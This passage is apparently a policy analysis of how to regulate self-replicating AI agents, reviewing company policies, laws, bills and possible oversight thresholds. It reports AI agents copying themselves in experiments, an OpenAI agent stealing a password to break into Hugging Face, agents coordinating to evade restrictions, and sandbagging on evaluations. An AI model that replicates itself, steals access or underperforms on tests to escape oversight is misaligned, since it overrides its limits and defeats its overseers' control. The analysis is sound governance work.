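Wen's safety argument holds only if outsiders can learn from the agents' behaviour. Anyone can read Automaton's code, but only an agent's creator has full audit rights, and the built-in rules require the agent to guard its reasoning and strategy. Wen was deliberately vague about which methods make money, because successful agents, like human traders, do not reveal theirs. The public would therefore learn least about the agents most able to pay for copies. Growth was also faster than Wen had planned for, and he reached the limit on his personal credit cards paying for servers.

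Researchers can publish what they learn about self-replicating agents without giving up control of them. Air and colleagues ran agents on isolated or rented machines that they could switch off, and reported their results in detail. The value of openness is a good reason to exempt such experiments from a ban, but a weak reason to release agents that nobody can stop.

### A licence and a cap on copies

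Supporters of licensing argue that self-copying agents are most dangerous when they are numerous and nobody can stop them. A cap limits the number of copies, and an accountable person can shut them down, so supporters conclude that an agent with both safeguards should be legal.

COAI Research proposes that a person review any agent that crosses a threshold for wealth, market influence or number of copies, while agents below those thresholds could operate freely. A public register would record each new copy and its parent. An outside authority could also shut agents down if their creator did not, although COAI warns that this power would be troubling in a free democracy.

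The cap would have to work quickly. If a population doubles every four days, one agent takes nearly 27 days to become 100, which leaves time for someone to review a report. In Palisade's experiment across four countries, each new copy took about 54 minutes on average. If every copy had kept reproducing at that pace, one agent would have become 100 in about six hours. A host would have to refuse any copy above the cap automatically, because an official who checked the register the next morning could be too late.

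The cap also has to cover all the agents one person runs. If each copy had its own allowance of 100, BobClaw's first hundred copies could make thousands more without breaking the rule. Alice could also get round a limit on each lineage by starting a second, unrelated agent.

Supporters of a ban can object that the accountable person might die, lose the passwords or be a figurehead. A licence could reduce the first two risks by expiring unless its holder regularly showed that they could still stop every copy. Qu and colleagues' approach to liability would help with figureheads, since it also covers people who enable or profit from an agent. Opponents of regulation complain that Alice would do the paperwork while criminals ignored it. But an unlicensed agent would be illegal before it harmed anyone, so hosts would have a reason to look more closely at accounts paid in advance.

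### What each position means for the four versions

| Version | Ban | Licence | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: breaks into machines | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal under existing hacking law |
| 2: rents machines, has no owner | Illegal to release | Illegal, because nobody can hold the licence | Legal; Ball would add an identifier and limits on physical activity |
| 3: rents machines, has an accountable person | Illegal unless the person approves each copy | Legal below the cap | Legal, with the person liable for harm |
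| 4: stays on its owner's systems | Depends on the wording | Legal, perhaps with registration | Legal |

All three positions forbid version 1, and hardly anyone has a reason to forbid version 4. The Beijing wording might cover version 4 by accident, because it makes no exception for an owner's own machines. The insurer would then need to approve each extra copy of its claims agent. A sensible ban would exempt version 4, since these approvals would bring little benefit to anyone outside the company.

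The disagreements are therefore about versions 2 and 3. People who favour a ban would forbid both Alice's agent and the release of an agent with no owner. People who favour licensing would forbid only the second, and people who would simply allow these agents would forbid neither.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that experiments or experience could settle. Nobody yet knows whether defenders could remove adaptive copies faster than they spread, or how many people a ban would deter. The CeSIA post and Ball both predict that a capable population would be extremely hard to eliminate, but they disagree about whether one can be prevented. The post calls for a treaty to stop one from arising, whereas Ball thinks prevention is impossible and wants institutions for living with such a population.

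Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If officials could find and delete every copy within an hour, the irreversibility argument would no longer apply, and many people who now support a ban might accept version 3. But someone who believes that a person should answer for anything that acts in the economy would still oppose version 2. Ball would let lawful ownerless agents trade, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further by exploring rights for the agents themselves.

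Who should bear the burden of proof also depends partly on values. The Beijing signatories would make developers show that their systems are safe, while Wen would release agents and watch what happens. Better evidence would reduce this disagreement, but people would still differ over what chance of permanent harm to accept in return for cheaper online services.

Much of the disagreement about version 3 could be tested. Researchers could let a licensed agent copy itself across ordinary commercial hosts, with the hosts' consent and a low cap on the number of copies. The licence holder would have to stop every copy at a time chosen by an outside inspector. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for a ban, while reliable success, including with agents that change their methods, would make it hard to justify forbidding Alice's.

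## How company policies, laws and bills have drawn the line so far

The companies that build the most capable models were among the first to write rules about self-replication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy in 2023 or 2024 that treated the ability to replicate as a reason for extra precautions. All three have since removed it from the abilities that trigger those precautions. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws whose coverage depends mainly on how much computation was used to train a model. Several laws and bills mention self-replication or something close to it, but seldom in the clause that defines which models they cover.

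### The companies' own policies

Under each of the three policies, the company lists dangerous abilities, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 requires tighter protection against misuse and theft of the weights. Under the first version, from September 2023, a model needed ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

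According to Air and colleagues, version 2 of the policy, in 2024, turned replication into a "checkpoint", which prompts further testing but does not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3, in 2026, left replication out of the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category, where a high enough rating can hold up a release, to a research category, which OpenAI studies but does not use to decide on releases.

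Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closest to describing the agents in versions 2 and 3 of the hypothetical. It set a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself "on hardware it rents". DeepMind dropped that level in February 2025 and added levels for the reasoning a model would need to deceive its overseers. A September revision addressed models that might interfere with people's ability to correct them or shut them down. An agent that openly rents servers for its copies and stops when told to would not raise either concern.

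Anthropic said it made the 2024 change because the abilities it had been testing did not in themselves call for ASL-3 safeguards. This is reasonable, since a copy on a rented server does no harm just by running, and the companies still test separately for the most worrying possibilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An agent that could break into well-defended machines would probably show up in the hacking tests first.

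OpenAI's reasons have held up less well. It tracks a risk only if, among other things, the threat is plausible and measurable, and the harm would be severe and either sudden or hard to undo. Palisade has since measured replication, and the main argument for a ban is that a release would be hard to undo.

Critics can also point out that the companies stopped treating replication as a trigger at about the time their models were becoming able to do it. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81%. The targets were easy, so this does not prove that Opus 4.6 would have met Anthropic's 2023 definition.

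The change made less practical difference than this suggests, at least at Anthropic. The company still put Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so the weights got the stronger protection anyway. But the safeguards against misuse targeted those weapons, and Opus 4 never refused Palisade's instructions to break into a server and replicate.

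### Laws in force

A company can rewrite its policy at any time, so laws matter more in the long run. Each law in the table measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American one is ten times that.

| Law | Which models it covers | Is self-replication named? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
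| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in a recital and in the Code of Practice | Test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | No, but it mentions models that evade control | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents |
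| New York's RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | Much the same as in California | No | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reports |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act applies a test of whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it does, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, number of users, level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Replication is not on the list, but a model that could run its own servers would score highly for autonomy.

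Recital 110 lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the risks that deserve attention. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties of its own, so this one doesn't by itself require anyone to test for replication.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gets much closer to doing so. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk for every model with systemic risk. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, and the Code lists self-replication as one possible source of it. Signatories must also decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept.

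Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so in Europe they must consider replication in a formal risk assessment, even though their own policies no longer require any action in response to replication alone. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

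California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses such risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own commitments. Within those limits, the company largely chooses which abilities to test and where to set its thresholds.

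The reporting rules leave a gap for replication. Suppose a covered model copied itself to a thousand rented servers, and the only harm was an enormous bill. The developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but this one caused neither. The developer would also have to report the episode if the model had deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model had used no deception, the developer might have nothing to report, although this is the kind of early warning a regulator would want.

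Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The bill they originally passed would have counted the "escape" of a model's weights as a safety incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

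California may also move towards outside checks. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026 and presented it as a response to that year's break-ins. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents were coordinating to get around their restrictions.

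The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. An early summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill's own definition is narrower on performance. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No system in Palisade's or Anthropic's replication tests came near either description.

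A separate ban, which matters more for replication, covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. They include the capacity to automate AI research and to bypass restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

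Self-replication is not one of the listed traits, but an agent that breaks into machines to copy itself would have the hacking trait. Automaton's agents can rewrite much of their own code, which might count as modifying their own functions. An agent that rents a server and makes an exact copy of itself could in principle have none of these traits, though in practice almost any current chatbot can deceive a person if asked to play a part.

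The bill's main weakness is the breadth of its list of banned traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors' press release attributes two of those traits to today's models, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call. Both could be true if courts read the traits narrowly, but people who face up to 20 years in prison need to know beforehand what is illegal. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

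The wording would be hard to apply even to the leading laboratories. One listed trait is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

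Stan reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. For large models, this licensing system would be much stricter than anything in force.

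Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar wants to follow it with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a narrow bill might not affect self-replication, because an AI that copies itself exactly isn't building a better AI.

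### Other bills in Congress and Parliament

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, does mention self-replication. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor. The bill would set up a federal programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-source release would count as deployment, so developers could not avoid testing by giving a model away. Within 360 days, officials would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that summarised the test findings. According to the text on congress.wiki, the findings to cover include "self-replication capabilities", scheming and the potential for use as a weapon.

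This duty is sensible because it would give legislators evidence before they chose a threshold. But the bill would collect it only from the largest models, even though models with as few as 14 billion weights copied themselves in the Fudan study. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

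In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Such an order would work well against an agent that rents its model from the developer, but not against one that runs on its own copy of the weights.

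In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published its text the day before. The bill targets AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or overpower the responsible human authorities. It would create criminal offences, provide for monitoring and limits on precursors to such systems, and require the government to seek a global ban.

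Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligent AI and Sobel's speech. Sobel told Parliament that such AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The definition depends on the damage a system could do to the state and doesn't mention replication. An agent that quietly rented a few servers to write blog posts would fall well outside it. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

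### Executive action in Washington and guidance in Beijing

The US government has so far relied on executive power. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare article calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system.

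Officials appear to decide case by case which models need attention. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Developers therefore have no public rule on whether a model's ability to replicate would delay its release, or on how officials would test for that ability.

Chinese guidance addresses replication more explicitly but imposes fewer requirements. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose list of future risks includes AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself and tries to take control from humans. A revision a year later made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework recommends precautions to developers and users, but it sets no threshold for replication and no penalty.

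Since 2023, China's binding rules have instead required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. An agent that copies itself between rented servers and has no public users could do a lot of harm without triggering these requirements.

### Which rules would reach a small open-weight model

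Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India in Palisade's experiment, is a good test case. Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for this one, the total is

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over half the European threshold of 10^25 and about 6% of the American threshold of 10^26. Alibaba would have needed roughly 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. The estimate is rough, but the model is very unlikely to be close to the American one.

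The California and New York laws therefore don't cover the model, and neither would Hawley's bill, even though it mentions self-replication. The Kill Switch Act targets the most advanced systems, so it probably wouldn't cover the model either. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply only to their own models. An export control can make a company withdraw a model from its own servers, but people who have already downloaded the file will still have it.

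The EU AI Act would require Alibaba to test its model and reduce the risks only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk, perhaps because of its autonomy. Until then, Alibaba has only basic duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who retrained the model to replicate more reliably would probably escape the Act's rules for model developers, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat people who modify a model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

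The precursor ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most likely of these measures to cover Qwen3.6-27B, because the ban has no minimum model size and Qwen3.6-27B has the hacking trait. The bill also forbids possession, so it could criminalise anyone in the United States who kept the file on a home computer, even if they used it only to summarise their email.

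## Where a threshold could sit, and why most systems fall below it

A good threshold for advance oversight would cover systems that can spread, but not other uses of the same models. Legislators have to choose which fact about a system brings it under oversight, and there are five main candidates.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest models, before release | Small models that can replicate | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
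| Tested capability | Models that replicate in a test | Models that inspectors test too little or with a weak harness | Perform badly on purpose |
| Permissions at deployment | Agents with network access, credentials and money | Agents that steal what they need | Add permissions later, or divide them among several agents |
| No accountable person | Agents whose owner has died or given up control | Owners who could stop an agent but don't | Name a figurehead |
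| Observed replication | Copies that are already running | Everything before somebody notices a copy | Make the copying look like ordinary cloud scaling |

### Training compute

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, without running a test. It also excludes nearly all models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. That is fewer than 1% of the more than 3,700 models in its full database. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not be sure.

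But training compute is a poor guide for replication. The estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3.6-27B assumes the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for an earlier generation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5, the generation in between, on considerably more data. If Qwen3.6-27B was trained on twice as many tokens, its training compute would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take more than 600 trillion tokens.

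Qwen2.5 72B is a firmer example of a self-replicating model below both thresholds. It made a working copy of itself in 90% of the Fudan team's trials in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with more weights can also take less compute to train. Qwen3.5-122B, which also replicated in Palisade's tests, uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the estimate for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

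A legislature could lower the threshold to cover these models. The smallest model that replicated in the Fudan study had 14 billion weights. If its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for the Qwen2.5 family, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 would cover such a model, but also many others. In mid-2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so the number above 10^24 was between 33 and that total.

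Any fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals for the end of 2028. The table shows the ranges they considered 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 (range 103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 (range 45 to 148) |

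Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and the number of competing companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

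A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. But as the threshold rose, small replicators would fall further below it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. A tenth of the Grok 4 run is already more than eight times the estimated training compute of Qwen3.6-27B.

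Developers can also get more ability out of the same amount of training. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways: retraining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. By its account, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds distillation, which trains a small model to keep much of a larger one's performance.

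That paper recommends counting inference, the computation a model does while it runs, alongside training. This would better measure what a model can achieve, but it would not help much in finding an agent that is copying itself. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so Qwen3.6-27B could write a million tokens with about 5 × 10^16 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of its estimated training compute. Within minutes, a popular chatbot would exceed any inference threshold low enough to catch one replicating agent.

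Compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability, even among the largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute is still a useful first screen for capable models. That is reasonable for dangers that appear first in the largest models, but replication has already appeared in much smaller ones.

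### Testing for replication

A capability threshold would measure replication directly. Suppose the law covered any model that made a working copy in an official test. GPT-5 made none in the 47 runs that Air and colleagues counted, so it would pass. But an agent with a low success rate can easily fail 47 times in a row. If its true rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)^47. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

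(1 − p)^47 = 0.05, so p ≈ 6%

A 6% success rate sounds low, but an agent can keep trying. Its chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%

This assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that always fails at the same step may do no better in 50 attempts than in one, while an agent that keeps notes on its failures may improve.

Inspectors could run more tests. After about 300 runs without a success, they could be 95% confident that the agent's true success rate was below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success. To be equally confident that an agent had less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, they would need about 15,000. They could automate most of the work, but they would have to repeat it for each new model and each serious change to the harness.

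Inspectors should try at least as hard as a determined hobbyist would, using the best public harness they can find, because more runs would not make up for a weak one.

A model may also recognise the test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs badly in an evaluation, often to avoid more oversight. Suppose a model could replicate in 20% of attempts but recognises nine tests in ten and deliberately fails those. It would succeed in 2% of tests, with about a 39% chance of no successes in 47 runs. Three hundred runs would almost certainly include at least one success. No number of runs would expose a model that recognised and failed every test, so inspectors would also need tests that look like ordinary work.

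Most replication tests measure only what an agent achieves alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent that needs a user's one-click approval to earn revenue is about as risky as one that can earn it alone. They propose tests in which a user gives no help in the first round and a little more in each later round, until the agent succeeds. For replication, this would show how much human help an agent needs to copy itself, which is more useful to a legislator than a pass or a fail.

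Even with a perfect test, a threshold based only on ability would now cover too many systems. Eleven of the 32 models in the Fudan study and seven of the ten in Palisade's main test made at least one working copy of a model, and newer general-purpose models will probably do better. The threshold would apply to a capable model whether it was used in a homework helper or a worm.

It would also give inspectors a lot to do. The European Union's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be four or five models above 10^25 per staff member by the end of 2028, not counting the small models that can replicate. Some of them will not be on sale in Europe, but the unit would still be short-staffed.

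### Permissions and the published scales of autonomy

An agent that can copy itself still needs a connection to other machines, and either credentials or money to use them. Whether it has these depends on how somebody sets it up. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations decide separately what an agent can do and what they will allow it to do. It describes five levels of permission. At the lowest, an agent acts only when a person calls on it. At the third, it carries out several steps while a person supervises, and at the fifth, it has delegated authority to act within agreed policies. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three levels.

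Feng and colleagues' scale, which several later papers use, is based on the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission |
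| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, so the same model can work at any level. A very capable agent might have to ask for approval before every action, while a simple one might run unattended all night.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Once a company had set them up, business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrived or a database changed. The index covers only prominent agents. It also cites a public list of more than 600 agentic products and a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

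*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the index. The two sources probably use different definitions. A level 5 agent in an office still has a customer who pays for it and can cancel it, whereas a self-sovereign agent would have no such customer.

A threshold at level 5 would therefore cover much ordinary office software, such as an agent that files invoices overnight with no supervision. It would also miss some replicators, because the scale does not measure copying. For example, BobClaw would be at level 4 if it asked Alice to approve each server rental, even if she approved two hundred of them.

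A list of specific permissions would work better as a threshold than a level of autonomy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs on a hosted virtual computer, has limited network access from its command line, and asks the user before paying for anything. HubSpot's Breeze agents can run without approval, but they mostly have access to a company's internal records. A coding agent with an open command line and a cloud account has much more of what it needs to copy itself than a Breeze agent, even if it checks with its user more often.

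The weakness of permissions as a trigger is that they can change in a minute. A user can add a payment card after the inspection, or an agent can steal a password, as OpenAI's system did before it entered Hugging Face. Permissions also exist only where somebody has set up the agent, so an inspector examining a file of weights can't tell what permissions future users will grant.

### An owner who can stop every copy

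The absence of an accountable person is a good trigger for the ownerless agents in version 2, and it puts little burden on ordinary users. Alice would only have to show that she is responsible for BobClaw and can shut it down. On its own, though, this trigger would cover some harmless programs, such as an abandoned bot that still posts the weather every morning. It would also miss agents whose owners are easy to find and able to stop them but choose to let them run.

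An agent with an owner may still lack an off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. The researchers read public documents and did not test the products, so those four may well have an undocumented off-switch. On some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once, which is a nuisance if one agent is faulty but is what an owner needs if copies are multiplying.

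For a self-replicating agent, the test should be whether the person can stop every copy, including copies of copies. A developer who can switch off the original but has no access to the servers its copies rent would fail the test.

### Waiting until copies appear

Legal oversight could instead begin only after someone observes an agent replicating. Inspectors would not have to predict anything, and nobody could dismiss the evidence as the product of an artificial test. The definition of replication would have to exclude ordinary cloud scaling, perhaps by counting only copies that can make further copies beyond the limits a person has set.

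But officials may learn of replication late. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its own agents were doing. A population that doubles every four days grows about elevenfold in that time. Observed replication is therefore a sensible backup for systems that the other triggers miss, but a poor choice as the only trigger.

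### Three conditions together

Because single triggers have problems, a threshold could combine three. A system would cross it only if it could copy itself, had the means to do so, and had no accountable person able to stop every copy. Inspectors could treat observed replication as proof of the first two conditions and use training compute to help decide which large models to test first.

| System | Can it copy itself? | Does it have the means? | Can an accountable person stop it? | Over the line? |
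|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Often, with a suitable harness | No | Yes, the provider | No |
| Customer-service agent | Possibly | Rarely | Yes, the company | No |
| Coding agent | Often | Often | Yes, the user | No |
| Self-scaling cloud service | Only by its operator's rules | Yes | Yes, the operator | No |
| Trading bot with a wallet | Usually not | It has money, but may have no way to rent servers | Yes, while the owner keeps control | No |
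| Ownerless self-funding agent | If its model is good enough | Yes | No | Yes, if it can copy itself |
| AI worm | Yes | It takes them from others | No | Yes |

Most of these systems fall below the threshold, for different reasons. A chat assistant may run on a model that could replicate, but it lacks the tools to do so. A customer-service agent may be able to draft a refund or change a booking, but neither action helps it gain access to a second computer.

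The coding agent comes closest to the threshold. It often meets the first two conditions, and only its user's control keeps it below. This seems right, because people use coding agents to set up servers every day. But the user must actually have that control. If a user starts an agent on a rented server, forgets about it and loses the password, the agent crosses the threshold without any change to its software. A trading bot with a capable model and access to a cloud account could cross it in the same way if its owner died.

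The worm is already illegal, so the threshold matters most for the ownerless agent. Even that agent would fall below it if its model were too weak to make a copy. A weak agent can still cheat a customer, so someone who wants a person to answer for everything that trades with the public would object to this gap and consider the third condition enough by itself. The combined threshold suits a legislature mainly worried about populations of agents that nobody can stop.

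An owner could try to avoid oversight by claiming to be in control. To prevent this, the law would have to require proof of control from anyone whose agent met the first two conditions. Owners of coding agents would therefore have a small duty even though their agents fall below the threshold. The companies that supply the agents could do much of this work, so officials might deal with several hundred products instead of millions of users. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so inspectors would learn something about most of them by testing a few models.

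### Combining or modifying harmless agents

A critic could object that several agents below the threshold may together be able to do what an agent above it can. Suppose Alice has a coding agent with no money, a shopping agent with her payment card, and an assistant that holds her passwords. None of them alone could rent a server and install a copy of itself. If they can message one another, the shopping agent can pay for the server, the assistant can log in, and the coding agent can install the copy. Crawley and Tanaka's model raises a similar problem about group size, since a larger population may be able to grow even when a small test group cannot.

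Divided control over agents is a serious objection to any law that relies on inspecting them one at a time. Staufer and colleagues point out that different companies often control the model, the harness and the place where an agent runs. The company that supplies a business platform can't foresee every use of it, and the customer can't see inside the model, so each could honestly report that its own part was harmless.

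The best response is to assess agents as one system if they share credentials or can give one another tasks. Feng and colleagues' definition of a user helps because it allows the user of one agent to be another agent. An inspector could follow the chain of users up to a person. Alice's three agents would then count as one system that could copy itself and had the means to do so, but it would stay below the threshold because Alice could stop all of it.

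This is harder to apply when the agents belong to different people. Alice can end the group's growth by herself if her agent is its only source of money, but not if fifty other owners have agents that could pay instead, even though every agent has an owner who can switch it off. The third condition would then have to require that some person or company, such as the service that carries the group's messages, can stop the whole group. If nobody can, the group is above the threshold.

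Someone can also modify a harmless agent after its release, or the agent can modify itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that copy their own software onto the internet and keep improving until they become dangerous months or years later. An inspection on the day of release would do little to prevent this.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model, prompts or tools, or moved it to a new environment, though renewal could be quick after a minor change. Applied strictly, this rule would be a heavy burden on a hobbyist who adds a tool every weekend. An agent like Automaton, which rewrites much of its own code, would invalidate its certificate through normal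 operation.

A narrower rule would require a new inspection only after a change that affects one of the three conditions, such as switching to a much stronger model, adding a payment method, gaining access to outside machines or changing owners. Adding a calendar would not require one. The rule would still miss a user who changed the agent and told nobody, but honest developers could follow it.

### Duties that rise in steps

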